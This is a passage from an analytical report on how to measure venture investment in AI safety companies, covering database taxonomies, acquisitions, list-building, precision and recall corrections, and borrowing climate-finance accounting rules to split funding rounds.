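when the money actually raised is Σ Rᵢ. The excess is Σ ((nᵢ − 1) × Rᵢ), which for WhyLabs is 4 × $10 million, or $40 million. The error is much worse for a larger company with more products. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, is a named leader in six categories and raised $125 million in late 2025. Adding WhyLabs and LangChain by category gives $800 million, though together they raised $135 million.

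Merging the lists and keeping each company once solves this problem, but it doesn't show how much of WhyLabs' $10 million was for safety. One option is to divide the round evenly, with $2 million for each of the five categories. If only risk management and agent evaluation count as safety, the safety investment is $4 million, a share of 0.4. But an even split assumes that the company spent the same amount on all five kinds of work, which is unlikely. The share also depends on how finely PitchBook divides the market. If PitchBook had merged agent evaluation into risk management, the share would have been 0.25.

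The lists of leaders can also be out of date. GeekWire found WhyLabs' founders working at Apple in 2025, when the startup's website already carried a notice that it was discontinuing operations. PitchBook still named WhyLabs a market leader in five categories the following year. It also listed Lakera as a leader in risk management, although New Market Pitch reports that the security company Check Point acquired it in 2025. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for working out which kinds of company to look for than for identifying those still raising money.

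### The whole round takes one label

Most published totals avoid this double counting by giving each deal a single label. The whole round, including any part that funds safety work, is then counted under the company's main business.

*Emerging Tech Indicator* (Riccio, 2026), a PitchBook report on early-stage deals involving fifteen of the most successful venture firms, sorts the deals of the fourth quarter of 2025 into 27 segments. It places LangChain's $125 million round in the AI segment, with the description "Language model framework for AI applications". Two months later, PitchBook's new taxonomy listed the company as a leader in AI risk management and agent evaluation, as well as in agent memory and development platforms. An analyst would count none of the $125 million as safety investment under the first label, but all of it if they included every company in the risk management category.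 The right figure is probably somewhere in between, but the analyst can't estimate it from either label.

Safe Superintelligence describes its whole purpose as safety, yet its $2 billion round in 2025 received the same label. Riccio groups it with two other "frontier labs" that raised $2 billion each, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, which is building an open-source alternative to the leading language models. The label records only that all three companies build advanced AI, so it can't be used to identify the one devoted to safety. Safe Superintelligence's round makes up 14% of the $14.2 billion that the report counts for AI in 2025, so how much of that total counts as safety investment depends largely on how this one company is classified.

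The cybersecurity segment's largest deal of the quarter was a $130.6 million round for 7AI, which makes a system that autonomously monitors customers' networks for threats. Like most of DataTribe's "AI SecOps" startups, 7AI falls outside the definition of AI security, so its safety share is 0. None of the descriptions of the segment's fifteen deals mentions protecting AI systems. Adaptive Security, which raised $81 million to simulate attacks with generative AI, is perhaps the nearest, since its product prepares customers for criminals who misuse AI. The segment's $643.1 million is therefore unsuitable even as a rough figure for AI security, because almost none of the companies it covers fit the definition.

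The cybersecurity label covers companies that protect AI systems as well as companies that use AI for security. DataTribe's count of AI security startups, for example, starts from cybersecurity seed deals. Fifteen deals chosen by a few top investors may easily include only one kind of company. The 7AI round probably also counts toward PitchBook's figures for AI. The report's estimate that AI made up 51.6% of deals in the quarter includes 63 added deals for AI applications in other segments, and it gives "agentic cybersecurity" as an example.

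Alice's August 2026 round could be counted as either AI security or content moderation. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that the company raised $140 million, led by the investment firm Apax Digital, and that it red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. That work sounds like AI security or assurance. But Alice used to be called ActiveFence, and two months before the round New Market Pitch discussed it as an established "trust-and-safety" business, in a group of companies that protect online platforms from abusive content. A search for AI security companies will miss the full $140 million if the database still lists Alice under content moderation, and will include all of it if the label has changed, even though some of the money presumably still pays for moderation.

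### Founders use the terms that sell

Databases rely partly on companies' own descriptions, so a founder's choice of words can determine which searches return the company. In 2026 founders had good commercial reasons to use the word "security", because customers were spending on it. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the AI assistant startup Town, told Dotan and colleagues that continuous security monitoring had once been too expensive but was now worth paying for. OpenAI held a separate session on cybersecurity on the day it launched its Astra model, and Nvidia's chief executive promoted cybersecurity as the next big market for AI. A startup that tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour can truthfully call its product a security tool when selling to these customers.

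New Market Pitch similarly argues that the best of the companies it ranks as leading AI safety startups sell protection against a specific failure, such as an agent misusing its access, rather than responsibility in general. Its rankings deserve some caution because it sells reports on this market, but the labels given to other companies fit the pattern. Dina (2026), in *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'*, calls the red-teaming firm Haize Labs an "AI reliability" startup. CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that is buying Fiddler, describes Fiddler's product as "agent observability". A search for "AI safety" could easily miss both.

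The labels companies prefer can also change. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, now presents his company's AI products as a move from security to safety, and Otto quotes him calling safety "the bigger opportunity". One of these products is a switch that lets a person stop any AI agent from outside the model. If other security companies do the same, keyword searches will find more investment in AI safety even if nobody does more safety work. An analyst comparing two years should apply the same definition to both and reread the descriptions of companies that have changed their wording.

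### Acquired companies disappear into the buyer

On 2 November 2026 CrowdStrike announced agreements to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode. Dreadnode's software looks for weaknesses in AI models and agents before customers deploy them, by attacking them with more than 100 known methods. These methods include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, but Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike expects to complete both deals in the fourth quarter of its 2027 financial year, subject to the usual approvals.

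The $495 million doesn't count as investment in safety under the formula, because when a whole company is sold, most of the money goes to its existing shareholders and doesn't pay for its work. Venture databases record such a sale as an "exit", so it shouldn't appear in deal value, and an analyst who adds it to the company's earlier rounds is mixing a sale price with funding.

After the sale, Fiddler will become Falcon Observe, a product on CrowdStrike's platform. CrowdStrike can then pay Fiddler's engineers out of its revenue, which is embedded safety spending that venture databases don't cover. Suppose a security company buys Fennel, which had been raising $10 million every two years. Measured safety investment falls by an average of $5 million a year, even if the new owner doubles the number of people testing chatbots.

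Such sales have become common. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports one from August, and New Market Pitch lists three from 2025, including the sale of Lakera.

| Company | Its safety-related work | Buyer | Buyer's main business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiddler AI | Monitoring agents | CrowdStrike (agreed 2026) | Cybersecurity |
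| Dreadnode | Attack testing | CrowdStrike (agreed 2026) | Cybersecurity |
| Haize Labs | Red-teaming | Beacon (2026) | Software |
| Enkrypt AI | AI security and governance | Anaconda (2026) | Tools for developers |
| Lakera | Guardrails | Check Point (2025) | Cybersecurity |
| CalypsoAI | Guardrails | F5 (2025) | Managing network traffic |
| Protect AI | Guardrails | Palo Alto Networks (2025) | Cybersecurity |

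WhyLabs' deal with Apple is even harder to trace. According to GeekWire, Apple acquired the right to hire certain employees and a non-exclusive licence to the startup's technology. It didn't buy the company in the ordinary sense, so a database could reasonably list WhyLabs as closed rather than acquired. The terms became public because the EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to report their mergers (Boyce, 2025, *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*). A smaller buyer could have kept the terms of the same deal private.

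These sales also make it harder to compare years. A list of companies that are independent today leaves out Lakera and Protect AI, and the money they raised before 2025. It will understate safety investment in earlier years and make recent growth look faster than it was. To avoid this, an analyst has to keep companies on the list after they are sold or closed, and count the rounds they raised up to that date.

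### Whether databases should have a safety category

One reasonable argument against adding a safety category is that there are too few deals, at least in frontier safety research. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, according to New Market Pitch, and Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion. Safe Superintelligence would have made up 98% of a category containing just these two, so the total would depend on one company's fundraising and be almost useless as a measure of investors' general interest in the field.

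Unclear category boundaries are a more serious problem. New Market Pitch's list of ten leading "AI safety" startups includes LMArena, which ranks AI models by asking people which answers they prefer. People may well prefer a less safe model, so LMArena's place on the list is doubtful. It raised $150 million in January 2026 and Goodfire raised the same amount a month later, so a category with both would be twice the size of one with Goodfire alone. A database provider that published a total for AI safety would have to defend many such decisions, and companies would have a reason to lobby for the label whenever it helped them sell.

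Finally, investors search by market. Someone considering an investment in a company like Fiddler wants to see its competitors, such as Arize AI, and has little use for a list that also includes a secretive research laboratory and a maker of robot sensors. Torrijos and George had investors and companies looking for acquisitions in mind as customers, and the 209 categories probably serve them better than a single safety category would.

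The main reply is that the missing total matters for public policy, because a government deciding what safety research to fund needs to know what private investors already pay for. If they spend heavily on monitoring tools for banks and very little on alignment, a public grant will probably achieve more in alignment. Market categories don't show this split, because they scatter the monitoring tools across several categories and leave out alignment research.

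PitchBook accepts the same difficulties in other fields. Climate tech is defined largely by purpose, its products range from batteries to software, and its borders are disputed. In Riccio's figures for 2025, it had only 23 of the 874 deals, and networking had its own entry with two. A total based on few deals is still worth publishing, with the companies named next to it so that readers can remove the largest one and see what is left.

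The argument about how investors search is sound, but it applies only to replacing the existing categories. PitchBook's standard verticals already cut across industries, and a safety tag could do the same, so that Fiddler stayed listed with its competitors and was also easy to find with other safety companies. Borderline cases would still be a problem, because a tag is all or nothing. It could show that LangChain does some safety work, but somebody would still have to decide how much of the $125 million to count.

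## Listing safety companies and adding up their rounds

An analyst who can't search a database for a safety tag can build a list of safety companies instead, look up their funding rounds and add them up. Every round by a listed company then counts in full, and every other round counts as zero. The work has six steps:

1. Write a rule for which companies count.
2. Gather candidates from several kinds of source.
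3. Check each candidate by hand against the rule.
4. Match company names, so that each company appears once.
5. Collect the rounds and remove duplicates.
6. Add up what is left, and correct the total for errors in the list.

### The inclusion rule

A good rule is specific enough that two people who apply it separately will mostly agree on which companies to include. "Companies working on AI safety" is too vague for that. A usable rule for AI assurance would be: "On the date of the round, the company's main product tests, monitors or audits AI systems for harmful behaviour." The rule includes the date because companies change what they sell.

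The rule also has to cover which funding rounds count. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counts only "pure-play" companies, whose core activity is reducing harm and failures from AI systems. It includes equity rounds of at least $300,000 and leaves out rounds of undisclosed size. The $300,000 minimum makes almost no difference to the total, since thirty rounds of $250,000 come to only $7.5 million. The pure-play requirement matters far more, because it excludes every company that does safety work among other things.

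It helps to try the rule on a few hard cases, such as Safe Superintelligence and the model-ranking company LMArena, before classifying the full list, and to write down each decision and the reason for it. If two people classify the same fifty companies and disagree about ten, the rule needs more work.

### Finding candidates

The usual first step is to search company descriptions for keywords. *Privately Held AI Companies by Sector* (Mutis, 2020) used a list of 5,300 AI companies that researchers had found this way in the commercial databases Crunchbase and Refinitiv. Official industry codes would have been a poor substitute, because only half of the 2,600 American companies on the list had one, and 49% of those were classified as "software publishers".

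Keywords work less well for safety than for AI, because the obvious words have other meanings. A company that uses cameras to spot warehouse workers without helmets may have both "AI" and "safety" in its description, though it does not make AI systems safer. "Alignment" can refer to teeth, wheels or sales teams. A search for "trust" returns "zero trust" products, which make a computer network check every user and device. "Assurance" can refer to data as well as AI. The Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market* covers companies that help organisations improve how they handle data, which is a different business from testing AI.

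Narrow technical phrases are safer search terms because they have few other uses. Researchers counting AI security firms for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found terms such as "prompt injection", "data poisoning" and "shadow AI detection" on the firms' websites. But searching for such terms only finds companies that write for technical readers, and other customers use different words. According to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), people in financial services much preferred to talk about risk management and governance, while some in the self-driving vehicle industry spoke of "safety performance testing". In a survey of business leaders for the same report, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red-teaming, so a company that red-teams chatbots for banks has good reason to describe its product in other terms.

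A language model can help with this, because it can read a whole website and compare it with the rule, whatever words the company uses. It should accept borderline companies at this stage, because a wrong inclusion takes a few minutes to catch by hand, but nobody will look again at a company that was wrongly rejected. It also needs an "unclear" option, since some websites are empty or block automated reading.

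Investors' portfolios and published market maps can reveal companies that both methods miss. Of the nine AI safety rounds that New Market Pitch counted in early 2026, the venture firm Lightspeed took part in three and Mozilla Ventures in two. One of Mozilla's was a $3.2 million round for Galtea, the kind of small company that is easy to overlook. Lightspeed invests in many kinds of technology, so most of its portfolio would be irrelevant. Even investors interested in safety may back companies that don't work on it, so a portfolio only provides names to check.

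### Checking the candidates

A careful check can remove many candidates from a list of AI security firms. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) started from the government's existing lists of cybersecurity and AI firms, then added names from Crunchbase, web searches and market maps. The researchers used a language model to read the shortlisted firms' websites and checked a sample by hand.

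| Stage | Firms left |
| --- | --- |
| Long list, including software security | 2,537 |
| Shortlist for AI security | 303 |
| Readable website | 268 |
| Clearly offers protection for AI systems | 108 |
| Active in the UK | 66 |
| Specialises in protecting AI systems | 14 |

Only 40% of the firms with readable websites belonged in the category. Another 147, or 55%, mainly used AI to improve ordinary cybersecurity, so counting the whole shortlist would have included more of these firms than firms that belonged. Dropping the 35 firms without readable websites treats missing information as a "no", when someone could have phoned them to ask what they do.

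The last step has the largest effect on the total. The 52 non-specialist firms active in the UK include Microsoft, Deloitte and Palo Alto Networks, and counting all of their finances as safety money would be absurd. The 14 specialists had raised £82 million. Some of these are arguable too, since one example, SECQAI, specialises in the use and security of quantum algorithms. The count is also old for such a young market. DSIT has since run a new survey of suppliers, which closed in January 2026 according to *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security*.

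### Matching names and removing duplicate rounds

One company can appear under many names. For *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021) used software to extract the names of AI organisations from Chinese web pages. Seven of the entries were the insurer Ping An and its units. Of the 3,156 entries that people reviewed, only 888 were separate companies. Names also change, as when ActiveFence became Alice. Website addresses and company registration numbers are more reliable than names for matching entries, though a renamed company may also have a new website.

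Duplicate rounds are harder to spot because two databases may list different dates and amounts for the same deal. One may use the announcement date and the other the closing date, or they may convert pounds to dollars at different rates. A reasonable way to find duplicates is to flag any two rounds by the same company within about three months of each other and check the original announcements.

Automatically merging rounds that look like duplicates would cause new errors. Guild.ai, which makes tools for controlling AI agents, disclosed a $14 million seed round and a $30 million Series A together in 2026. These are separate rounds totaling $44 million, so a program that kept only the larger would undercount by $14 million. A database that recorded a single $44 million round would have the right total, but adding its figure to another database's two rounds would give $88 million.

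### Correcting for precision and recall

Any list will contain some companies that don't belong and miss some that do. If an analyst knows roughly how often each happens, a simple formula corrects the total:

estimate = flagged value × precision ÷ recall

Flagged value is all the money raised by companies on the list. Multiplying it by precision, the fraction of it that belongs there, removes the false matches. Dividing the result by recall, the fraction of all safety money that the list includes, gives the true total.

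Suppose a search flags $500 million of investment, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6. Then $400 million of that is real safety investment, and the estimated total is $400 million ÷ 0.6, or about $667 million. If the recall is 0.4 instead, the same list gives an estimate of $1 billion, and the difference is all investment in companies the search missed.

Precision and recall both have to be calculated by money, not by the number of rounds or companies. LMArena raised $150 million of the $439 million that New Market Pitch counted as AI safety funding in early 2026. If LMArena doesn't belong there, eight of the nine rounds are still correct, so precision is 0.89 by number of rounds but only 0.66 by money. Harmonic Security had raised about £20 million of the £82 million that DSIT's researchers found for AI security specialists. A list that missed only Harmonic would have included 13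 of the 14 specialists, so its recall would be 0.93 by number of companies but only 0.76 by money.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the analyst can check the companies on the list, or a random sample if there are too many. To measure recall, the analyst has to sample companies that the search did not flag and see how many should have been included, because checking the list can't reveal what it missed.

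Checking how many safety companies a search missed is laborious because they are rare. Suppose a search flags 76 of the 7,176 AI deals that PitchBook counted for 2025, leaving 7,100. The analyst checks a random 200 of these and finds that two, or 1%, are by safety companies. This suggests that the search missed 71 deals, almost as many as it flagged. But with only two found, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 250. Even if the analyst found none, the search could still have missed a hundred.

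A better plan is to sample unevenly. The analyst can check every very large round, since there aren't many and one mistake about a billion-dollar company could outweigh everything else. Most of the remaining checks should cover the categories where databases usually put safety companies, such as cybersecurity and developer tools, with a light sample of the rest. The analyst then needs to estimate the missing money separately for each group, because pooling the samples without adjusting for their different sampling rates would make safety companies look far more common than they are.

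### A test of Crunchbase's AI labels

Arnold and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, worked with the software company Amplyfi to run a test of this kind for AI companies in China. They wanted to know how many of these companies an analyst would miss by relying on the labels and descriptions in Crunchbase and PEData, a Chinese database.

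The researchers began with 235,000 Chinese-language documents, mostly technology news and web search results. One machine-learning model picked out the names of organisations, and a second identified sentences that described an organisation as involved in AI. Together the models produced about 30,000 names. The researchers chose the more promising ones for review, which gave them the 888 companies, and then looked up each one in both databases.

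| | Crunchbase | PEData | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company is in the database | 768 (86%) | 786 (89%) | 857 (97%) |
| Label or description mentions AI | 134 (15%) | 140 (16%) | 184 (21%) |

The databases had nearly all the companies but seldom marked them as AI. Because the models made mistakes, some of the 704 unmarked companies might have had nothing to do with AI, so the researchers checked a random 40 by hand. They found meaningful AI activity at 28, or 70%. (An endnote in the paper gives 79% without explaining the difference.) Applying 70% to all 704 gives about 493 unmarked AI companies. Adding the 184 marked ones makes about 680, so the two databases' labels and descriptions together had a recall of roughly 27%, and Crunchbase's alone had about 20%. With only 40 companies in the sample, the combined recall could plausibly be from 24% to 32%.

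These numbers would understate recall for an analyst who wanted only companies whose main business is AI. CSET's researchers counted any company with real involvement in AI, and their examples of unmarked companies include a television maker with voice control and a delivery service that uses AI to assign orders. They also measured recall by number of companies, and the missing ones may have had a larger or smaller share of the money. The test is from 2021, long before Crunchbase introduced micro-industries. The researchers acknowledged that they chose the companies for review by rough criteria and couldn't rule out bias.

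Still, the first row of the table is encouraging for anyone listing safety companies, because the databases usually had the company but not the label. If the same is true of safety, an analyst can search the web for names and then look up the rounds in Crunchbase or PitchBook. The UK government's first count of its AI industry also supports searching the web for names. DSIT's *AI Sector Study* compiled a long list of 3,421 companies, mostly with software that reads websites, and used 217 keywords and categories to cut it to 3,170. Just under a third of the companies on the long list had also turned up in other sources, including Crunchbase and the British investment database Beauhurst. The rest apparently came from web reading alone.

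### Estimating what is missing from two lists

There is a cheaper way to estimate how many companies a search has missed, which is to compare two lists made independently. If the first has n₁ companies, the second has n₂, and m are on both, the estimated number of companies in total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one analyst finds 60 safety companies by searching websites, another finds 45 by going through investors' portfolios, and 30 are on both lists. The first list contains 30 of the second analyst's 45 companies, or two-thirds. If those 45 are typical of all safety companies, the first list's 60 companies should be about two-thirds of the total, so the total is about 90. The two lists together contain 75 different companies, so about 15 are missing from both.

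The weak point is the assumption that the lists are independent. Both analysts will almost certainly find Goodfire, and both may miss a three-person startup that has never issued a press release. Suppose there are 150 safety companies, 50 well known and 100 obscure, and each analyst finds 40 of the well-known ones and 10 of the obscure ones. By chance, about 32 well-known companies and one obscure company would be on both lists. The formula would then give 50 × 50 ÷ 33, or about 76, which is about half the true number.

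In CSET's data, Crunchbase marked 134 of the 888 companies as AI, PEData marked 140, and at least one of them marked 184, so both must have marked 90. The formula gives 134 × 140 ÷ 90, or about 208 AI companies, while the hand check implied about 680. Both databases were presumably much more likely to mark a company that sells AI than one that uses it in televisions, so their overlap was large and the estimate far too low.

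Some mistakes make the estimate too high. If five of the 30 shared companies have different names on the two lists and the analyst doesn't match them, m falls to 25 and the estimate rises from 90 to 108. Two lists that cover different regions will also share too few companies. But lists of startups usually depend on the same news coverage and famous investors, so it's best to treat the result as a minimum.

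N is also a number of companies, which doesn't convert directly into money. In the example, 15 of the 90 companies, or one in six, are missing. They are probably smaller than the companies the analysts found, so their share of the money is likely to be much less than a sixth. The exception would be if both analysts misjudged a large company and left it out, which the formula can't detect.

### Undisclosed sizes and late reports

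Some companies announce a round without saying how much they raised. Leaving these rounds out, as New Market Pitch does, amounts to counting them as zero. That is acceptable if the analyst presents the total as a minimum and says how many rounds are missing.

The alternative is to fill in a typical amount, but the total then depends on which average is used. In New Market Pitch's data for 2025, the median AI safety round was $9 million, while a few large rounds pulled the mean up to about $25 million. If four rounds have no size, using the median adds $36 million and using the mean adds about $100 million. The median is usually the better choice, since companies have more reason to publicise a large round than a small one. A median for the same stage is better still, because seed rounds are usually much smaller than Series C rounds. The published total should show the filled-in amounts separately.

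Better data can sometimes replace guesswork. Beauhurst tracks both announced and unannounced investments in British companies, according to DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025). A British total based on Beauhurst data may therefore be more complete than an American total based on press releases, and comparing the two could overstate British investment relative to American investment.

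Small rounds also reach the databases late. Carta, which manages share records for startups, had recorded just over $2.3 billion of American "pre-seed" investment (the earliest outside money) for the first quarter of 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *Pre-Seed Funding Ecosystem Shows Signs of Stability in Early 2026* (2026) reports that the final figure was likely to be close to $2.9 billion, which means Carta had recorded about 79% of it. If safety startups follow the same pattern, $40 million of recorded pre-seed money for the latest quarter suggests a final figure of about $50 million. The same adjustment would overstate large rounds, because the press reports a $150 million round on the day it is announced.

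The list of companies can be out of date too. According to DSIT's sector study, a new company takes time to become visible through its website or accounts, so the study's count of companies registered in the latest year was probably too low. An analyst should repeat the search for candidates after six months or a year, and update the rounds of companies already listed.

### How many British companies do AI safety

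The UK government has published several counts of companies in this area, and they differ widely. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, DSIT estimates that 524 firms in the UK supply AI assurance: 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialised assurance companies and 33 firms that adopted AI and do the work in-house. Only the 84 would normally belong on a list of specialists.

The count of 84 specialists seems to come from an economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics. The same report covers a survey of 1,347 business leaders, but that survey was about their knowledge of assurance, not the number of suppliers. DSIT compares the 84 with the 17 in a 2023 study and concludes that the market has grown significantly. Some of the fivefold increase may be real, but the two numbers come from different studies, and a wider search or a looser definition of a specialist could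 have produced much of it.

The sector study for 2024 has even higher numbers. It used a language model to tag 5,862 AI companies by what their websites showed them developing or using. The model tagged about 880 companies (15%) "AI assurance", about 880 (15%) "AI security" and about 530 (9%) "AI safety". A company can have all three tags, so the counts can't be added together. The tags also don't measure how much of a company's work is for safety. This method finds about 880 AI security companies in Britain, compared with 14 in DSIT's count of specialists.

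The researchers knew that companies exaggerate, so they tightened their rule for what counts as an AI company when so many businesses started to mention AI in their marketing. Anyone who repeats a safety count each year will probably have to tighten their rule too, and should then apply it to earlier years.

### Two counts from one publisher

New Market Pitch also publishes a count for AI governance, with the same $300,000 minimum and nearly the same period. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI governance market?* (2026) reports $337.6 million in 13 rounds, compared with about $439 million in nine rounds in the AI safety count for 2026, up to May. The rounds named in the two articles account for both totals.

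| Company | Raised ($ million) | In safety count | In governance count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | 150 | Yes | No |
| Goodfire | 150 | Yes | No |
| Braintrust | 80 | No | Yes |
| WitnessAI | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Guild.ai (two rounds) | 44 | No | Yes |
| JetStream Security | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| Complyance and Haast | about 32 | No | Yes |
| Fiddler AI | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| OPAQUE | 24 | No | Yes |
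| Portkey | 15 | No | Yes |
| Iridius | 8.6 | No | Yes |
| AIM Intelligence | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenBox AI | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Galtea | 3.2 | Yes | No |
| Skipr | 2 | Yes | No |

(The amounts for Portkey and for Complyance and Haast come from subtracting the other rounds from published totals.)

Adding the two counts gives $777 million, but five rounds worth $134 million are in both. Counting those rounds once, the companies raised about $643 million in 17 rounds. Even this total has no clear meaning because it mixes two definitions. The two-list formula would be equally misleading here. It would give 9 × 13 ÷ 5, or about 23 rounds, but Goodfire is missing from the governance count because it does a different kind of work, not because the publisher overlooked it.

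Some of the differences are hard to explain by how safety is defined. The safety count leaves out Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI in use, even though it has categories for both. It includes LMArena, whose rankings have less to do with safety. Swapping the two would lower the safety total from $439 million to $369 million.

A much larger exclusion affects 2025. New Market Pitch's AI safety total for that year is about $626 million, so it can't include the $2 billion round that PitchBook recorded for Safe Superintelligence. Adding that round would bring the total to about $2.6 billion. Leaving it out may well be right, given how little outsiders know about the company's research, but a reader who sees only "$626 million for AI safety in 2025" can't tell that someone made this decision.

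### Shares of cybersecurity deals

The most recent figures for AI security are shares of deals. DataTribe takes cybersecurity seed deals from PitchBook's data and sorts them into categories itself. AI security made up close to a quarter of American cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026), and more than a third in the third quarter, according to Zorz.

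The total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly between the two quarters, so AI security's share of deals rose a little faster than its number of deals. If the total had fallen from 60 to 57, for example, AI security deals would have gone from about 15 to at least 19 or 20. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend. The figures also leave out later rounds, where most of the money is, and include no dollar amount for AI security even at the seed stage.

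DataTribe's category probably also misses some relevant companies. In the second quarter, all but one of the companies in it were securing AI agents, but products involving agents also appeared under cloud security, application security and third-party risk. Some of those products may protect agents, and others may use agents to do ordinary security work. Telling them apart would require the same hand check that DSIT's researchers did.

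PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) gives a higher figure, attributing 50.5% of cybersecurity venture deals worldwide in 2025 to "AI-native cybersecurity". That label seems to describe security companies that build their products on AI, whatever those products protect. DSIT's researchers excluded such companies. PitchBook's figure therefore probably doesn't belong in a series with DataTribe's numbers, where it would make AI security appear to fall from half of all deals to a quarter and then recover to a third.

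## Splitting a funding round between safety and other work

If we use a list of safety companies, we count each funding round either entirely as safety investment or not at all. That works for Fennel but not for companies that also do other work, such as the largest AI companies. Statisticians who measure climate and environmental spending have had the same problem for decades. They use three rules for money with several purposes: count it by its main purpose, count a fixed percentage, or count only the extra cost.

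The amount of a funding round that counts as safety investment depends heavily on the method used to split it. For example, Sorrel AI, an invented company, raises $100 million to build a model that answers patients' questions for hospitals. It will spend $85 million on building, running and selling the model, and $15 million on safety: $8 million for staff who test for dangerous advice, $4 million for the computing they use, and $3 million for doctors who review risky answers.

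| Method | Safety share | Safety investment ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary purpose | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed coefficient, at the percentages most aid donors use | 0.3–0.5 | 30–50 |
| Adding up budget items | 0.15 | 15 |
| Extra cost, compared with a less careful competitor | 0.09 | 9 |

Outsiders rarely see a budget like Sorrel's, so they usually have to choose a method without knowing how close its estimate comes to the $15 million.

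### Primary purpose

The UN's standard for environmental accounts counts an activity in full if its main purpose is to reduce pressure on the environment or to use natural resources more efficiently, and otherwise excludes it. As de la Fuente and Pizarro explain in *Primary and secondary purpose* (2025), a draft guidance note for the next version of the standard, putting each activity in exactly one category prevents double counting. But the rule also produces low estimates. The environmental sector is only 1–2% of European GDP under this rule, partly because it leaves out activities such as public transport, whose main purpose is to move people.

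Under the primary-purpose rule, Sorrel's safety share is 0 because its main purpose is to sell software to hospitals. If every AI company spent 15% of its money on safety, the rule would still put total safety investment at zero.

It can also be hard to decide what the main purpose is. Eurostat's *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017), a handbook for national statisticians, lists several possible tests, including people's real intentions, their stated intentions, and the technical nature of the work. Eurostat prefers technical nature, which means looking at what the goods and services are suited to do, regardless of intention. Real intentions are hard to observe, and stated ones may be unreliable. The choice of test matters a great deal for AI companies, because many of them write at length about their intentions but disclose very little about their spending.

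UN guidance on government spending has a simpler test, which classifies an organisation with several functions by the purpose that accounts for most of the money. Where that is unclear, Eurostat suggests looking at who pays. A programme that encourages people to play sport for their health counts as health spending if the health ministry funds it and as recreation if the sports ministry does. The payer in a funding round is usually a venture firm, whose main function is to make a profit, so Eurostat's test would classify almost no round as safety.

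### Fixed coefficients

The best-known fixed percentages come from foreign aid. Governments give each aid project a score, called a Rio marker, for how far it pursues the aims of the UN conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the officials who do the scoring, defines three scores and a blank.

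| Score | Meaning | Share that donors usually count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 ("principal") | The donor would not have funded the project without this objective | 100% |
| 1 ("significant") | The project has other main aims, but its designers adjusted it to serve this objective too | 30–50% |
| 0 ("not targeted") | An official checked the project and found no significant aim of this kind | 0% |
| Blank | Nobody has checked | – |

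Donors added the percentages later because they needed amounts of money to report to the UN's climate convention. The marker system itself doesn't include them, and the OECD calls it descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) covers thirty donors, twenty of which mainly use fixed percentages. All twenty count principal projects in full except Switzerland, which counts 85%. For significant projects, eight donors (including the EU) count 40%, six count 50%, two usually count 30%, and Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count 100%. A $100 million project marked as significant could therefore count as $30 million of climate finance for Canada and $100 million for Poland.

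Sorrel would probably score 1, since safety is a deliberate part of its plans but not the reason the company exists. Counting 40% of the round as safety investment gives $40 million, nearly three times the true figure.

A fixed percentage can be wrong for every project and still give the right total, as long as it equals the average share. Some evidence suggests that 40% or 50% is too high for climate projects. France's development agency works out a climate share for each of its projects. Among those that count as significant, the most common shares are 22% for adapting to climate change and 23% for limiting it, while France's other aid agencies apply a flat 40%. Finland's most common figures for significant projects are 20% and 10%. These are the most common values, not averages, so they don't prove that 40% is too high, but all of them are well below it. The charity Oxfam uses 30% in its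 low estimate and considers the donors' own discounts too generous in many cases.

Few donors seem to have tested their percentages. In *Climate finance*, a Development Initiatives study of aid reporting, officials commonly said they had chosen their figure because it was a reasonable approximation or matched what other donors used. Nobody has measured the average safety share of AI companies either, so an analyst who borrows the 40% has even less reason to think it is right.

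The scores are unreliable too. Development Initiatives describes a review of Denmark's climate aid for 2016 to 2018 in which the reviewers disagreed with the original score for more than half of the project commitments. Denmark had followed the OECD's guidance, but the guidance left too much to judgment. The European Court of Auditors found that similar projects in the EU budget had received different percentages, and that the percentages for nine of the 24 research projects it examined were unreasonable. For Sorrel, a one-point change in the score moves the estimate by $40 million or $60 million.

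Under one of the conditions in the OECD's handbook, a project is likely to score 0 if it only avoids doing harm or reduces the damage that it would itself cause. Most safety work inside an AI company is of this kind, because it aims to make the company's own models less dangerous. Applied strictly, the condition would give Sorrel a 0. It might do the same for much larger AI companies, except for research that other developers can use. An analyst therefore has to drop the condition or accept that most embedded safety spending doesn't count.

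Other conditions also work well here. A project can't earn a score of 1 just by vaguely declaring its intent or obeying the law. Signs that it deserves the score include specific activities and indicators for tracking results. Sorrel could meet these conditions by naming its tests and publishing how often the model gives dangerous advice.

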